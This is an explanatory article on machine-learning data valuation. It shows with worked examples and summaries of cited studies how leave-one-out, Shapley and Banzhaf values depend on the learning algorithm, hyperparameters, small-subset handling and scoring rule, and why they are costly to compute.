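# Why Shapley and leave-one-out data values depend on the learning algorithm and cost so much to compute

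## What a data value is and how it is calculated

Data valuation is a branch of machine learning that assigns each training example a data value, a number that measures how much the example contributes to a model's performance. An example might be a patient record paired with a diagnosis. Some examples contain information found nowhere else in the dataset, others repeat what similar examples contain, and a few have the wrong label and make the model worse. A data value can also be calculated for a whole source, such as all the records one hospital supplied.

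The two best-known methods, leave-one-out and the Shapley value, both train models on different subsets of the data and compare the models' scores. The values therefore depend on the kind of model and its settings, take many training runs to compute, and are affected by any randomness in each run.

Data values can help find mislabelled examples. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) took three datasets with some wrong labels, inspected the examples in order of Shapley value, lowest first, and found the wrong labels early. Inspecting in order of leave-one-out value worked reasonably well for a logistic regression, but was only about as good as random inspection for the other two models.

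Another use is deciding what data to collect. In the same work, Ghorbani and Zou valued the records of 1,000 patients in UK Biobank, a British health database, for predicting cancer. They then fitted a second model to estimate a patient's value from the record alone, and used it to choose among 2,000 new candidates. The cancer predictor improved faster with these patients than with patients chosen at random or by leave-one-out value.

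Data values can also be used to divide payments among the people whose data trained a model. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were motivated by a system they were building with a large American hospital. Patients put part of their medical records on a data market, analysts pay to train a model on them, and the patients share the payment. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing payments among artists in a similar way. They fine-tuned an image model on different combinations of paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and calculated each painter's share of a generated picture from how much that painter's work raised the model's probability of producing it.

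### From a subset of data to a score

A data value needs three ingredients. The first is the training data. The second is the learning algorithm, written A: the whole procedure that turns a dataset into a trained model, including the type of model, its hyperparameters (settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate) and any random choices along the way. The third is the scoring rule, written V, which measures how well a trained model does on held-out data, meaning data kept out of its training. Accuracy is the usual choice. Together they define the utility of any subset S of the training data:

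U(S) = V(A(S))

V is the score of a model that the learning algorithm A trains on the subset. Ghorbani and Zou treat A and V as black boxes, so the definition works for any learning algorithm and any score. It also means that an example has no value by itself. The same patient record can have a higher value for a logistic regression than for a neural network. Ghorbani and Zou call this dependence "reasonable and desirable".

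The empty subset also needs a score, even though it contains no data to train on. Jia and colleagues set this score to zero. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, use the score of the best constant guess, as does the example below.

The marginal contribution of example i to a subset S is the change in utility when i joins it, U(S with i) − U(S). An example has one marginal contribution for each subset of the other examples, and these can vary widely. The methods differ only in how they reduce them to one number.

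### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out (LOO) value uses just one of them, the marginal contribution to all the other training data. With N for the full training set:

LOO(i) = U(N) − U(N without i)

Statisticians used the leave-one-out (LOO) idea long before the term "data valuation" existed. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1977 paper by R. Dennis Cook. "Cook's distance" measures how much a regression's predictions change when one observation is removed. The LOO value instead measures the change in the model's score.

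A dataset of three points on a line illustrates the calculation. Point A is at 0 and has a negative label, while B at 4 and C at 10 have positive labels. (From here on, A means this point, not the algorithm.) The learner is one-nearest-neighbour, which gives any new point the label of the closest training point. The score is accuracy on four validation points, of which 0.5 and 1 are negative and 3 and 8 are positive.

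| Training subset | What the model predicts | Validation points it gets right | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | a constant guess | two of four | 0.5 |
| A | negative everywhere | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |
| B, or C, or B and C | positive everywhere | 3 and 8 | 0.5 |
| A and C | negative below 5, positive above | 0.5, 1 and 8 | 0.75 |
| A and B | negative below 2, positive above | all four | 1 |
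| A, B and C | negative below 2, positive above | all four | 1 |

Each point's LOO value is the accuracy in the last row minus the accuracy in the row that leaves out only that point. Without A, the accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5, so A gets 1/2. Without B, it falls to 0.75, so B gets 1/4. Without C, it stays at 1, so C gets 0. A learner that put the boundary between A and B somewhere else could give the same three points different values.

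If we add a fourth training point that is an exact copy of B, both copies have a LOO value of 0, because removing either one leaves the other at 4, so the boundary stays at 2 and accuracy stays at 1. Removing both lowers accuracy to 0.75, just as removing the single B did. The information at position 4 is as valuable as before, but no point's LOO value reflects this. A data buyer who discarded every example with a LOO value of 0 would discard both copies and C, and be left with a model that predicts "negative" everywhere.

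*Data Valuation in Machine Learning*, a survey by Sim, Xu and Low, raises the same objection for nearest-neighbour models in general: two owners with identical data both get zero, whatever the validation set. This always holds for one nearest neighbour, but when more neighbours vote, each copy has its own vote, and removing one can change a prediction. The problem can also occur without exact copies. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates this with clustered points, where every point that shares its cluster with another gets a LOO value of zero because its neighbours keep the decision boundary in place when it is removed, and only the one isolated point gets a nonzero value.

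In a large real training set, almost every example closely resembles others. Kwon and Zou measured the effect in classification datasets of 200 points with a tenth of the labels flipped. In small subsets, correctly labelled points had clearly higher average marginal contributions than mislabelled ones. In subsets of more than 150 points, the confidence bands of the two groups overlapped in every dataset. LOO uses only the largest subset, which contains every point except the one being valued.

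### The Shapley value

If a copy hides an example's contribution, the remedy is to look also at subsets from which the copy is missing. The Shapley value does this for every possible subset. Take all the subsets of a given size s that do not contain i, and average i's marginal contribution over them. Call that average Δ(i, s). With n training examples there are n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1, and the Shapley value is the plain mean over them:

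Shapley(i) = [Δ(i, 0) + Δ(i, 1) + … + Δ(i, n − 1)] / n

For the original three points the sums are short.

| Point | Joining the empty set | Joining one other point (average of two cases) | Joining both other points | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | (1/2 + 1/4) / 2 = 3/8 | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| B | 0 | (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/24 |
| C | 0 | (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 1/8 | 0 | 1/24 |

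The fourth column is the LOO value. C has a LOO value of 0 but a Shapley value of 1/24 because it helps in one case, raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75 when A is present and B is not.

With the copy of B restored, the Shapley values are 17/48 for A, 3/48 for each copy of B, and 1/48 for C. Each copy still has some value because it adds 1/2 when it is added to A alone and 1/4 when it is added to A and C. It adds nothing when the other copy is already present, so each copy is worth less than the single B was (3/48 against 8/48).

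Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out a cleaner general case. Suppose the data fall into groups of m interchangeable points, and the model needs one point from each group, at a cost ρ for every group it lacks. With m of two or more, every LOO value is zero. Line the points up in random order, and a point contributes ρ only if it comes first of its group, which happens one time in m, so its Shapley value is ρ/m. The copies split the credit evenly. (In the three-point example the split is less tidy, since C can partly stand in for B.)

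Although Shapley values average over all subset sizes, someone who keeps the examples with the highest values may still pick several near-copies, because each value is fixed before the picking starts. In Bai and Zhi's experiment with ten groups and room for ten points, the top ten by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups, while a procedure that chose each new point based on those it already had covered 9.7.

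Jia and colleagues also define the Shapley value in a second way. Examples are added one at a time in random order, each is credited with the change in utility when it is added, and its credits are averaged over all possible orders. In the order A, C, B, the credits are 0 for A, 1/4 for C and 1/4 for B. In the order B, A, C, they are 0 for B, 1/2 for A and 0 for C. The two definitions agree because, in a random order, an example is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2 or any other possible number of examples before it, and every set of that size is equally likely to be the one before it. Both definitions need the utility of every subset for an exact calculation, and each additional example doubles the number of subsets.

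### The axioms

The formula comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered a game in which any group of players, a "coalition", can earn a known amount together, and looked for a rule to determine what each player should expect from the game. He set out conditions the rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. When this rule is applied to data, the training examples are the players and the utility of a subset is its earnings. Earlier work on the price of personal data had done something similar with stylised utilities, simple enough to yield a closed formula. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou, and separately Jia and colleagues, instead used the score of a trained model as the utility. The method is now known as *Data Shapley*, from the title of Ghorbani and Zou's paper.

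Machine-learning papers usually state four axioms. An example that never changes the utility of any subset gets zero (the null-player axiom). Two examples that make the same difference to every subset get the same value (symmetry). If the score is a sum of two scores, such as the numbers of correct answers on two test sets, each example's value is the sum of its values under the two (linearity). The values of all the examples add up to the utility of the full dataset, minus the empty set's score if it has one (efficiency, which Jia and colleagues call group rationality). In the three-point example, 7/24 + 4/24 + 1/24 is 1/2, the gain from 0.5 to 1. Shapley's original list had only three axioms because its efficiency axiom also covered the null player. As given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, that axiom requires any group containing all the players who matter to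 share all the earnings, so a player who doesn't matter gets nothing.

Efficiency holds because the credits in any one arrival order are the successive changes in score from the empty set to the full dataset, so they add up to the difference between those two scores. Averaging over orders leaves this total unchanged.

Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three axioms and state that any valuation meeting them must be the Shapley value, up to a constant factor. This claim is too strong, because LOO also meets all three. It gives zero to an example that never changes performance and equal values to two interchangeable examples, and when two performance measures are added, each example's LOO values add too. LOO fails the fourth axiom, efficiency, because its values in the three-point example add up to 3/4 when there was only 1/2 to share out. Adding efficiency to the other three axioms singles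 out the Shapley value, but many machine-learning authors would give efficiency up.

### Semivalues, or doing without efficiency

Three game theorists had already worked out what remains without it. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory without Efficiency*, called the remaining rules semivalues and showed that every one of them is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on subset size. In the notation used above:

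semivalue(i) = q(0)·Δ(i, 0) + q(1)·Δ(i, 1) + … + q(n − 1)·Δ(i, n − 1)

The weights q(s) are zero or more, add up to 1, and fully determine the semivalue. LOO puts all the weight on the largest subset size, while the Shapley value spreads it equally over all sizes. The Banzhaf value, which dates from John Banzhaf's work in 1964, gives every subset the same weight, so the weight of each size is proportional to the number of subsets of that size.

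| Semivalue | Weight q(s) on subset size s | Weights for three points (sizes 0, 1, 2) | Values of A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOO | 1 for s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 |
| Shapley | 1/n | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/24, 4/24, 1/24 |
| Banzhaf | (number of subsets of size s) / 2^(n − 1) | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 5/16, 3/16, 1/16 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf weights are similar for three data points but diverge quickly as the dataset grows. In a dataset of 21 points, the 20 points other than the one being valued form one subset of size 20 and 184,756 subsets of size 10. The Shapley value gives the subset of size 20 a weight of 1/21, as much as all the subsets of size 10 combined. The Banzhaf value gives that same subset a weight of less than one millionth.

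Wang and Jia (2022) favour the Banzhaf value in *Data Banzhaf* because its rankings hold up better when training is random. They define weights per subset instead of per size. Their w(k) is the weight on each subset of size k − 1, scaled so that the weights of all the subsets add up to n. For the Banzhaf value, w(k) is therefore n/2^(n − 1) for every k. Multiplying w(s + 1) by the number of subsets of size s and dividing by n gives the weight for size s in the notation used here.

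Dubey and colleagues considered the efficiency axiom natural for dividing something fairly, but unnecessary for describing a player's prospects in a game. Kwon and Zou apply the second view to machine learning. Multiplying every Shapley value by ten violates efficiency by changing the sum, but it leaves the ranking the same, and a ranking is all that anyone needs to find bad labels. Wang and Jia add that a utility such as accuracy is often not directly related to money, so there is little reason for the values to add up to it. Without efficiency, however, the weights are no longer unique. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues whose totals agree for every utility function must be the same semivalue, so specifying the totals determines the weights.

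These arguments seem right for cleaning data, but payment is harder. Sim and colleagues point out that efficiency matters when the values are themselves the payments. If they add up to less than the revenue, some of it is wasted, and if they add up to more, someone has to cover the difference. They also mention that any set of values can be rescaled to fit a fixed total. Wang and colleagues rescale even Shapley values in their royalty scheme, after setting negative ones to zero.

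But rescaling the Banzhaf value to satisfy efficiency makes it lose linearity, according to Sim and colleagues' comparison of methods. If a model earns money from two tasks, a contributor's payment under rescaled Banzhaf values can depend on whether the accountant values the tasks separately or together. Shapley values, without rescaling, give the same payment either way.

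## How the choice of model changes the values

None of the Shapley axioms guarantees that a contributor's payment stays the same when the learning algorithm changes. Each utility U(S) is the score of a model the algorithm trained on S, so swapping a logistic regression for a random forest can change every utility even if the data and the validation set stay the same. In game theory terms, the players are the same but each coalition has a different payoff, so this is a different game with its own Shapley values.

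The axioms still hold in the new game created by changing the model, but they do not require a point's value to stay close to its value in the old one. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, accept that the axioms guarantee some equity "within a given game", but object that this is little evidence that the valuation as a whole is fair.

### The same three points under other learners

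The earlier example had three training points, A at 0 (negative), B at 4 and C at 10 (both positive), and validation points at 0.5 and 1 (negative) and 3 and 8 (positive). We can keep these points but replace the one-nearest-neighbour learner with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the positions of the training points in each class and gives a new point the label of the nearer average.

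When a subset has one point in each class, both learners put the boundary halfway between the two points, and when it has only one class, both predict that class everywhere. So seven of the eight subsets score the same as before, and only the full set's score changes. The mean of B and C is 7, so the boundary moves from 2 to 3.5. This puts the validation point at 3 on the wrong side, and accuracy falls from 1 to 0.75.

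| Point | Joining the empty set | Joining one other point (average) | Joining both others (LOO value) | Shapley value | Shapley value under one nearest neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/24 | 7/24 |
| B | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2/24 | 4/24 |
| C | 0 | 1/8 | −1/4 | −1/24 | 1/24 |

C's Shapley value has gone from slightly positive to negative, and its LOO value from 0 to −1/4, although C is the same correctly labelled point. C always shifts the mean, but it has no effect on the nearest-neighbour boundary when B is present, because B is closer to that boundary.

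The order is still A, B, C. The full set contains all three points, so a change in its score moves every Shapley value by the same amount, here 1/4 divided by 3, or 2/24. Changing the learner can reorder two points only if it changes the scores of subsets that contain one of them and not the other. *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula from Jia and colleagues that gives the exact difference between two points' values. For points i and j, Shapley(i) − Shapley(j) is the average of U(T with i) − U(T with j) over every subset T that contains neither point, taken first within each size of T and then over the sizes.

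Only two subsets leave out both B and C, the empty one and A alone. B and C score the same by themselves, so which one has the higher value depends on whether A and B together score higher than A and C together.

A third learner reverses that order. Suppose a clinic considers a missed case worse than a false alarm, so it uses a nearest-neighbour rule that divides all distances to positive points by four. With A and C, the boundary is at 2 and the rule classifies all four validation points correctly. With A and B, or with all three, the boundary is at 0.8, so the rule misclassifies the point at 1 and accuracy is 0.75. The Shapley values are 5/24 for A, −1/24 for B and 2/24 for C.

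If three people each owned one of the points and divided the gain in accuracy by Shapley value, C's owner would get a share of one twelfth under one nearest neighbour, one third under the clinic's rule, and minus one sixth under class means.

Ghorbani and Zou describe a similar effect in synthetic data with 50 features, where a third-order polynomial determines how likely each label is. A neural network can fit the curved boundary but a logistic regression cannot, so points that improve the network can harm the logistic regression.

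Models also differ in which training points affect a given prediction. For a nearest-neighbour model these are the closest points, and for a decision tree they are the points in the same leaf. *Local Shapley* (2026) proposes saving computation by calculating values only over these points. It also tests the effect of using one model to select the relevant points and a different one to score them. Using a decision tree for selection and a weighted nearest-neighbour model for scoring made the values moderately less accurate, and the loss was greater for pairs of models with less similar structures.

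### How closely real models agree

Ghorbani and Zou measured the agreement between models in an appendix. Using data from the 22 UK Biobank health centres, they built balanced datasets for predicting ten kinds of cancer and calculated each centre's Shapley value with a logistic regression, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier. For each cancer, they compared the models' rankings of the centres by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

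| Models compared | Mean over ten cancers | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.52 | 0.18 (lung) | 0.80 (melanoma) |
| Random forest and nearest neighbours | 0.42 | 0.16 (rectum) | 0.57 (other skin cancers) |
| Logistic regression and nearest neighbours | 0.32 | −0.17 (secondary cancers of the respiratory and digestive organs) | 0.53 (breast) |

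(Their text misprints the first mean as 50.52, but the ten individual figures average 0.52.)

This is moderate agreement at best, and with only 22 centres, sizeable correlations can arise by chance. Two unrelated rankings of 22 items have a correlation outside the range −0.42 to 0.42 about 5% of the time. The −0.17 is therefore compatible with no relation and is not evidence that the two models benefit from opposite data. Seven of the ten correlations between logistic regression and random forest fall outside this range, but only three of the ten between logistic regression and nearest neighbours do.

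Some of the disagreement may not come from the models. The values are estimated by sampling, and training a random forest involves chance, so two valuations with the same model would not match perfectly either. Ghorbani and Zou do not report the correlation between two such valuations. On the other hand, the centres differ in size, and a centre with many patients probably gets a high value under any model, which would raise the correlations between models.

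Two models can agree much more closely. In *Optimizing Product Provenance Verification using Data Valuation Methods*, Yousuf, Mayer and colleagues (2025) valued oak samples from around the world. The ratios of stable isotopes in the wood help to establish where a tree grew, and European enforcement agencies use models trained on these ratios against sanctioned Russian timber. Shapley values from a Gaussian process regression and from a random forest ranked the samples very similarly, though the paper shows this only in plots, without a correlation coefficient. The models may have agreed because both in effect interpolate between similar samples.

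In the same work, they compared a random forest that predicts isotopes from a location with one that predicts the location from isotopes. The two rankings agreed well for American samples and less well for European ones. How well values carry over from one model to another seems to depend as much on the dataset as on the pair of models, so it has to be checked in each case. Diehl and Wilson praise one medical-imaging study for repeating its valuation with other architectures, and say that most researchers skip this step, probably because even one valuation takes a lot of computation.

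### Borrowing values from a cheaper model

The long computing time also gives people a reason to hope that values carry over between models, because they could then calculate values with a fast "source" model and use them for a slower "target" model. *CS-SHAPLEY* (Schoch, Xu and Ji, 2022) tested this on nine datasets, and estimated that computing Shapley values for a small neural network would have taken nearly four months on just one of them.

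Schoch and colleagues ranked the training points by their value under a logistic regression, then removed them one at a time, starting with the highest, and retrained a neural network after each removal to track its accuracy. If the values carry over, the network should lose accuracy quickly, as the logistic regression does. They tested LOO, two existing Shapley-type methods and their own variant, CS-Shapley, whose score gives priority to accuracy on a point's own class. The network's accuracy curves looked much like the logistic regression's, and they concluded that Shapley-based values generally transfer to other models, even neural networks.

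Shapley values were not computed for the network itself, since the purpose was to avoid that calculation. The network evidently depends on many of the same points as the logistic regression, but its Shapley values might still rank them quite differently.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs and more conservative error estimates. Transfer to the neural network mostly worked, except on one dataset where over 95% of the examples belonged to one class. The effect was small, though, and in many cases perhaps absent. Transfer to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, mostly failed. They judged every method ineffective on five of the nine datasets. No obvious characteristic of the data predicted where transfer would fail, so practitioners have little guidance when choosing a source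 model.

Part of the trouble may lie in the values rather than the transfer. The logistic regression was deterministic, yet under two of the Shapley-type methods no point stayed among the highest-ranked in all 20 runs, and a ranking that unstable would be a poor guide for any target. Semmler and de Benito Delgado attribute the instability to too small a sampling budget.

Wu and colleagues compared how two models' Shapley values rank the same training images. One model was a nearest-neighbour classifier, a popular stand-in for other models because a formula gives its exact Shapley values quickly. The other was a neural network with three hidden layers. The training data were 1,000 images of handwritten digits, some of them adversarial, meaning that small deliberate changes make a network misread them. All 100 validation images were adversarial, so the adversarial training images should have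 been the valuable ones. Wu and colleagues estimated the network's Shapley values using a method with proven error bounds. The rank correlation between these estimates and the nearest-neighbour values was 0.08.

They then sorted the images by the network's values, cut the list into 100 groups and compared the group averages. The correlation rose to 0.22, so the nearest-neighbour values contain a little information about which groups matter.

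### Why a weak correlation can still find bad data

Wu and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of clothing images. They found the wrong labels faster with the same kind of nearest-neighbour values than with any other method they tried, including Shapley estimates for the network they were training on those images.

Two rankings can both be good at finding wrong labels and still correlate poorly with each other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training points have wrong labels, and two models both rank those 100 lowest but order the points within each group independently of each other. Both rankings find every wrong label, but the Spearman correlation between them is only about 0.27. In general, the correlation is close to 3p(1 − p), where p is the share of points with wrong labels, so with 3% wrong labels it would be about 0.09.

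Different models can easily give the lowest values to the same points, because a wrong label harms almost any model. A rank correlation also depends on the order of points in the middle of the ranking, where values may differ little. Semmler and de Benito Delgado found that most values were close to zero and that noise determined much of the order among them.

This does not explain why the correlation was only 0.08, though. The adversarial images should have clustered at the top of the ranking, just as wrong labels cluster at the bottom. If they made up even a tenth of the training set, and both sets of values had ranked them first, the correlation should have been around 0.27 or higher. Wu and colleagues mention a more likely reason in passing. Their nearest-neighbour classifier used features from a network's last hidden layer, so its values leave out whatever an image contributed to learning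 those features.

Values borrowed from another model can work better than the target model's own. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on one collection of handwritten digits and tested it on another, keeping only the training images with positive values. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 47.0% with nearest-neighbour values, and to 44.9% with sampled Shapley values from the logistic regression itself. The gap is small, but it may be because the nearest-neighbour values are exact, while sampling adds noise to the logistic regression's values.

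All these uses need only a rough division of the data into good and bad. But payment requires a specific amount for each contributor, including those in the middle of the ranking, where values from different models are least likely to agree.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers of large language models face the same problem, and usually train a small "proxy" model of a similar design to choose their data. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested the limits of this practice in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods picked the other four. They then checked whether the training sets that gave the largest model a low loss on a test also did so for the small models.

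The losses of a proxy with 57 million parameters, trained with about 175 times less computation than the largest model, generally correlated well with the largest model's losses. For a proxy with 40 million parameters, trained with about 370 times less computation, the correlation stayed high on four of the six tests but was poor on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The proxies were at most 19 times smaller than the largest model, but the gap in computation was wider because small models also train on less text. On two tests, the losses of proxies no more accurate than random guessing still closely followed the large model's.

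That is much stronger agreement than a correlation of 0.08, but Khaddaj and colleagues made a much easier comparison. They compared rankings of ten whole training sets, some as different as an encyclopedia and a general web crawl, across models of the same type. Wu and colleagues got 0.08 when they compared different types of model on their rankings of 1,000 single images.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested single training examples, using image classifiers and an attribution method that estimates each example's effect on the loss without retraining. These estimates are not Shapley values, but they raise the same question of how much the choice of model matters. For the ImageNet photo collection, estimates from the largest model predicted its actual losses on random training subsets with a rank correlation of 0.21. Estimates from a model 1,000 times smaller predicted them almost as well,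 with a correlation of 0.19, but even the largest model's estimates were weak predictors.

Choosing training text was more demanding. Text chosen using proxies of every size tested was better for the 760-million-parameter model than randomly selected text, but the benefit began to shrink once a proxy used only a quarter of that model's computation.

Later work suggests that a proxy can be large enough and still give misleading rankings because of a single hyperparameter. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 "data recipes", different ways of mixing, filtering and deduplicating text. With a commonly used learning rate, a proxy of 125 million parameters ranked the recipes very differently from a model of a billion parameters whose settings were tuned for each recipe. When the proxy used a much smaller learning rate, the rank correlation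 between the two rose above 0.95. Some of the recipes were close variants of one another, which probably made their order easier to change than that of ten very different training sets.

### Whether the dependence is a fault

Ghorbani and Zou call the dependence on the model reasonable and desirable. They assume that the user already has a dataset, a learning algorithm and a score. For that user, a value computed with another model can be wrong. In the three-point example, the clinic gets all four validation points right if it drops B, but only three if it keeps it. Values computed with ordinary nearest neighbours would lead the clinic to keep B and perhaps drop C.

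*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) calls dependence on the learning algorithm "undesirable for many use cases". A company deciding which data source to buy, or a marketplace setting a price, has to value the data before anyone has analysed it, and that analysis often determines the type of model and its hyperparameters. The paper describes this as a main hurdle to using existing valuation methods in practice, and its own method leaves out the learning algorithm.

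*SecDVA* (2026) is also about data markets, but it takes the opposite approach and defines a dataset's value in terms of the buyer's model, including its starting parameters. The same dataset could then be worth almost nothing to a buyer whose model has already learned from similar records and a lot to one whose model hasn't. This definition seems right for a private sale to a buyer who already has a model, but it cannot give a seller one price to advertise to everyone, which is what Just and colleagues want.

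When several learners are plausible, one compromise is to define the utility of each subset as its average score under those learners. Because the Shapley value is linear in the utility, each point's value is then the average of its values under the separate learners. For the three learners above, this gives 17/72 for A, 5/72 for B and 2/72 for C. But each extra learner requires another full valuation, and someone still has to decide which learners to include and how to weight them.

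The choice of utility function matters when money depends on it. Diehl and Wilson warn that a valuer acting in bad faith can search among defensible utility functions for one that favours particular contributors. Even an honest valuer has no agreed principle for choosing between them.

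## How training settings and the scoring rule change the values

After choosing the type of model, someone defining the utility function still has to set the hyperparameters, pick a scoring rule and a validation set, and decide what the algorithm should do with subsets far smaller than anyone would normally train it on. Many of these choices have no effect on the finished model. Diehl and Wilson point out that the learning task dictates only what the algorithm does with the full dataset, while a Shapley value also depends on what it does with every smaller subset.

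### Subsets too small to train on

In one example, an analyst has 1,000 records with 100 variables each and fits an ordinary least squares regression, the standard way to predict a number from a weighted sum of variables. The predictions guide a company's inventory, and the analyst divides the resulting profit among the records by Shapley value. When a subset has fewer than 100 records, infinitely many sets of regression weights fit it equally well, so its utility is undefined. The Shapley value gives every subset size from 0 to 999 the same weight, so a tenth of the weight falls on marginal contributions that involve an undefined utility. More than a tenth of the profit may depend on these contributions, because a model usually improves fastest with its first few records.

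Diehl and Wilson describe several ways to handle small subsets without changing the final regression. The analyst can switch to ridge regression for these subsets. It penalises large weights and so has a single answer for any number of records, and anyone with only 80 records would probably have used it. If no method could guide purchases from so little data, the analyst can instead give small subsets the same score as the empty set. A simpler model, or a different procedure for choosing the model, is also defensible when data are scarce.

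An analyst can also exclude small subsets without noticing. By default, the data valuation package OpenDataVal ignores subsets of fewer than five points, whatever the algorithm or dataset.

In the three-point example with one nearest neighbour, A, B and C had Shapley values of 7/24, 4/24 and 1/24. Suppose the valuer considers subsets of fewer than three points too small to learn from, and gives them all the empty set's score of 0.5. The final model still has an accuracy of 1, but all three points now have a value of 4/24. In any arrival order, the first two points add nothing to the score and the third adds the whole gain of 1/2, and each point is equally likely to come third. Such a rule also tends to even out the values in larger datasets, because it credits all the early progress to whichever point brings the subset up to the minimum size.

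LOO uses only the full dataset and the subsets that lack one point, so the rule can change LOO values only if its threshold is high enough to include subsets of n − 1 points. In the three-point example above, those subsets are the pairs, which the rule rescored, so the LOO values changed too. Adding the copy of B makes four points, so LOO uses subsets of three, which the same rule does not rescore.

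| Point | LOO value with or without the rule | Shapley value without the rule | Shapley value with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 17/48 | 12/48 |
| B | 0 | 3/48 | 4/48 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 3/48 | 4/48 |
| C | 0 | 1/48 | 4/48 |

C's Shapley value quadruples, but the LOO values don't change. The Banzhaf value also barely changes in large datasets, because almost all subsets are close to half the size of the full dataset. With 1,000 records, its weight on subsets of fewer than 100 records is practically zero.

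### Fixed or retuned hyperparameters

Hyperparameters that suit the full dataset may not suit a tenth of it. With fixed hyperparameters, a data value measures how much an example helps a model trained with those settings. Retuning them for each subset makes tuning part of the learning algorithm, and U(S) is then the score of the best model someone could get from S.

The clinic's rule from the previous section was a nearest-neighbour classifier that divided distances to positive points by four. We can, for example, treat this divisor as a hyperparameter that is either four or, as in the ordinary version, one, and choose the better setting for each subset.

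| Point | Divisor fixed at 1 | Divisor fixed at 4 | Divisor retuned for each subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7/24 | 5/24 | 8/24 |
| B | 4/24 | −1/24 | 2/24 |
| C | 1/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |

For the full dataset, tuning picks a divisor of 1, so the final model is the same in the first column as in the last. But B's value halves and C's doubles. With the right divisor, A needs only one of them for a perfect score, and it doesn't matter which. (The example tunes and scores on the same four validation points to keep things short. In real use, tuning needs held-out data of its own, or the best of several settings will look better than it is.)

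Retuning the model for each coalition seems better for setting payments. In game theory, a coalition's payoff is what its members could achieve on their own, and people with only their own data would tune their model to it. Fixed settings make more sense for finding the examples that harm one particular model. Diehl and Wilson leave the effect of tuning on data values as an open problem.

Experiments on whole datasets suggest that training settings can matter a lot. Wang and colleagues, whose work on proxy models ranked 23 data recipes, trained language models of 125 million parameters on the web dataset DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave the better model at the lower of two typical learning rates, in both validation loss and average accuracy on five benchmarks, but the stricter version did better at the slightly higher rate.

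They explain such reversals with a single training step. If the learning rate is η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η·a + (η²/2)·c

Here a measures how well the step's direction matches the direction that would lower the validation loss, and c measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the step. Suppose one dataset has a = 1 and c = 8, and another has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.0096 and the second by 0.0079. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.06 and the second by 0.07, so the ranking reverses. With a small enough learning rate only a matters, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual. Batch size, weight decay and the amount of training text affected their rankings less than the learning rate did.

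They argue that a dataset's quality should mean the best performance it allows after tuning, and the same argument applies to subsets in a Shapley calculation. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Their study took more than 20,000 training runs to compare 23 datasets, and a Shapley value needs scores for far more than 23 subsets. It is also unclear whether their faster substitute would work for data values, because a marginal contribution compares two subsets that differ by only one example.

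### Rescaling the score

Scoring a regression by the square root of its mean squared error, rather than by the mean squared error itself, can change the data values even though both scores rank models in the same order. Data values depend on the differences between scores, and taking the square root does not scale all differences equally.

Suppose a dataset consists of three points, X, Y and Z. The model's accuracy is 0.70 when trained on X alone, 0.60 on Y alone, 0.90 on X and Z, and 0.97 on Y and Z. By the pairwise formula in the previous section, X's Shapley value exceeds Y's by the average of 0.10 and −0.07, which is 0.015. The same models can instead be scored by their number of predictions per mistake, 1/(1 − accuracy), which rises whenever accuracy rises. The scores are then about 3.3 for X alone, 2.5 for Y alone, 10 for X and Z, and 33 for Y and Z, so Y's Shapley value exceeds X's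 by about 11.

An increasing transformation of the score doesn't change LOO rankings. A point's LOO value is U(N) minus the score without that point. U(N) is the same for every point, so the ranking depends only on the order of the scores without each point, which the transformation preserves. In the example, Y has the higher LOO value on both scales. The sizes of the values still change, so payments based on them can change too.

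An increasing transformation of the score also cannot reverse the Shapley ranking of two points if one is at least as good as the other in every subset that either could join. A, B and C meet this condition, because A is never worse than B and B is never worse than C. A correctly labelled point and a mislabelled one usually meet it too, which suggests that a search for wrong labels is fairly safe from such reversals.

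### How far payments and filters can move

Diehl and Wilson measured the effects of three kinds of ambiguity on three classification and two regression datasets, chosen with a preference for medical and social data. They used logistic regression for classification and ridge regression for the rest, and changed one choice at a time:

- the size below which a subset gets the empty set's score, from no threshold up to 10% of the dataset;
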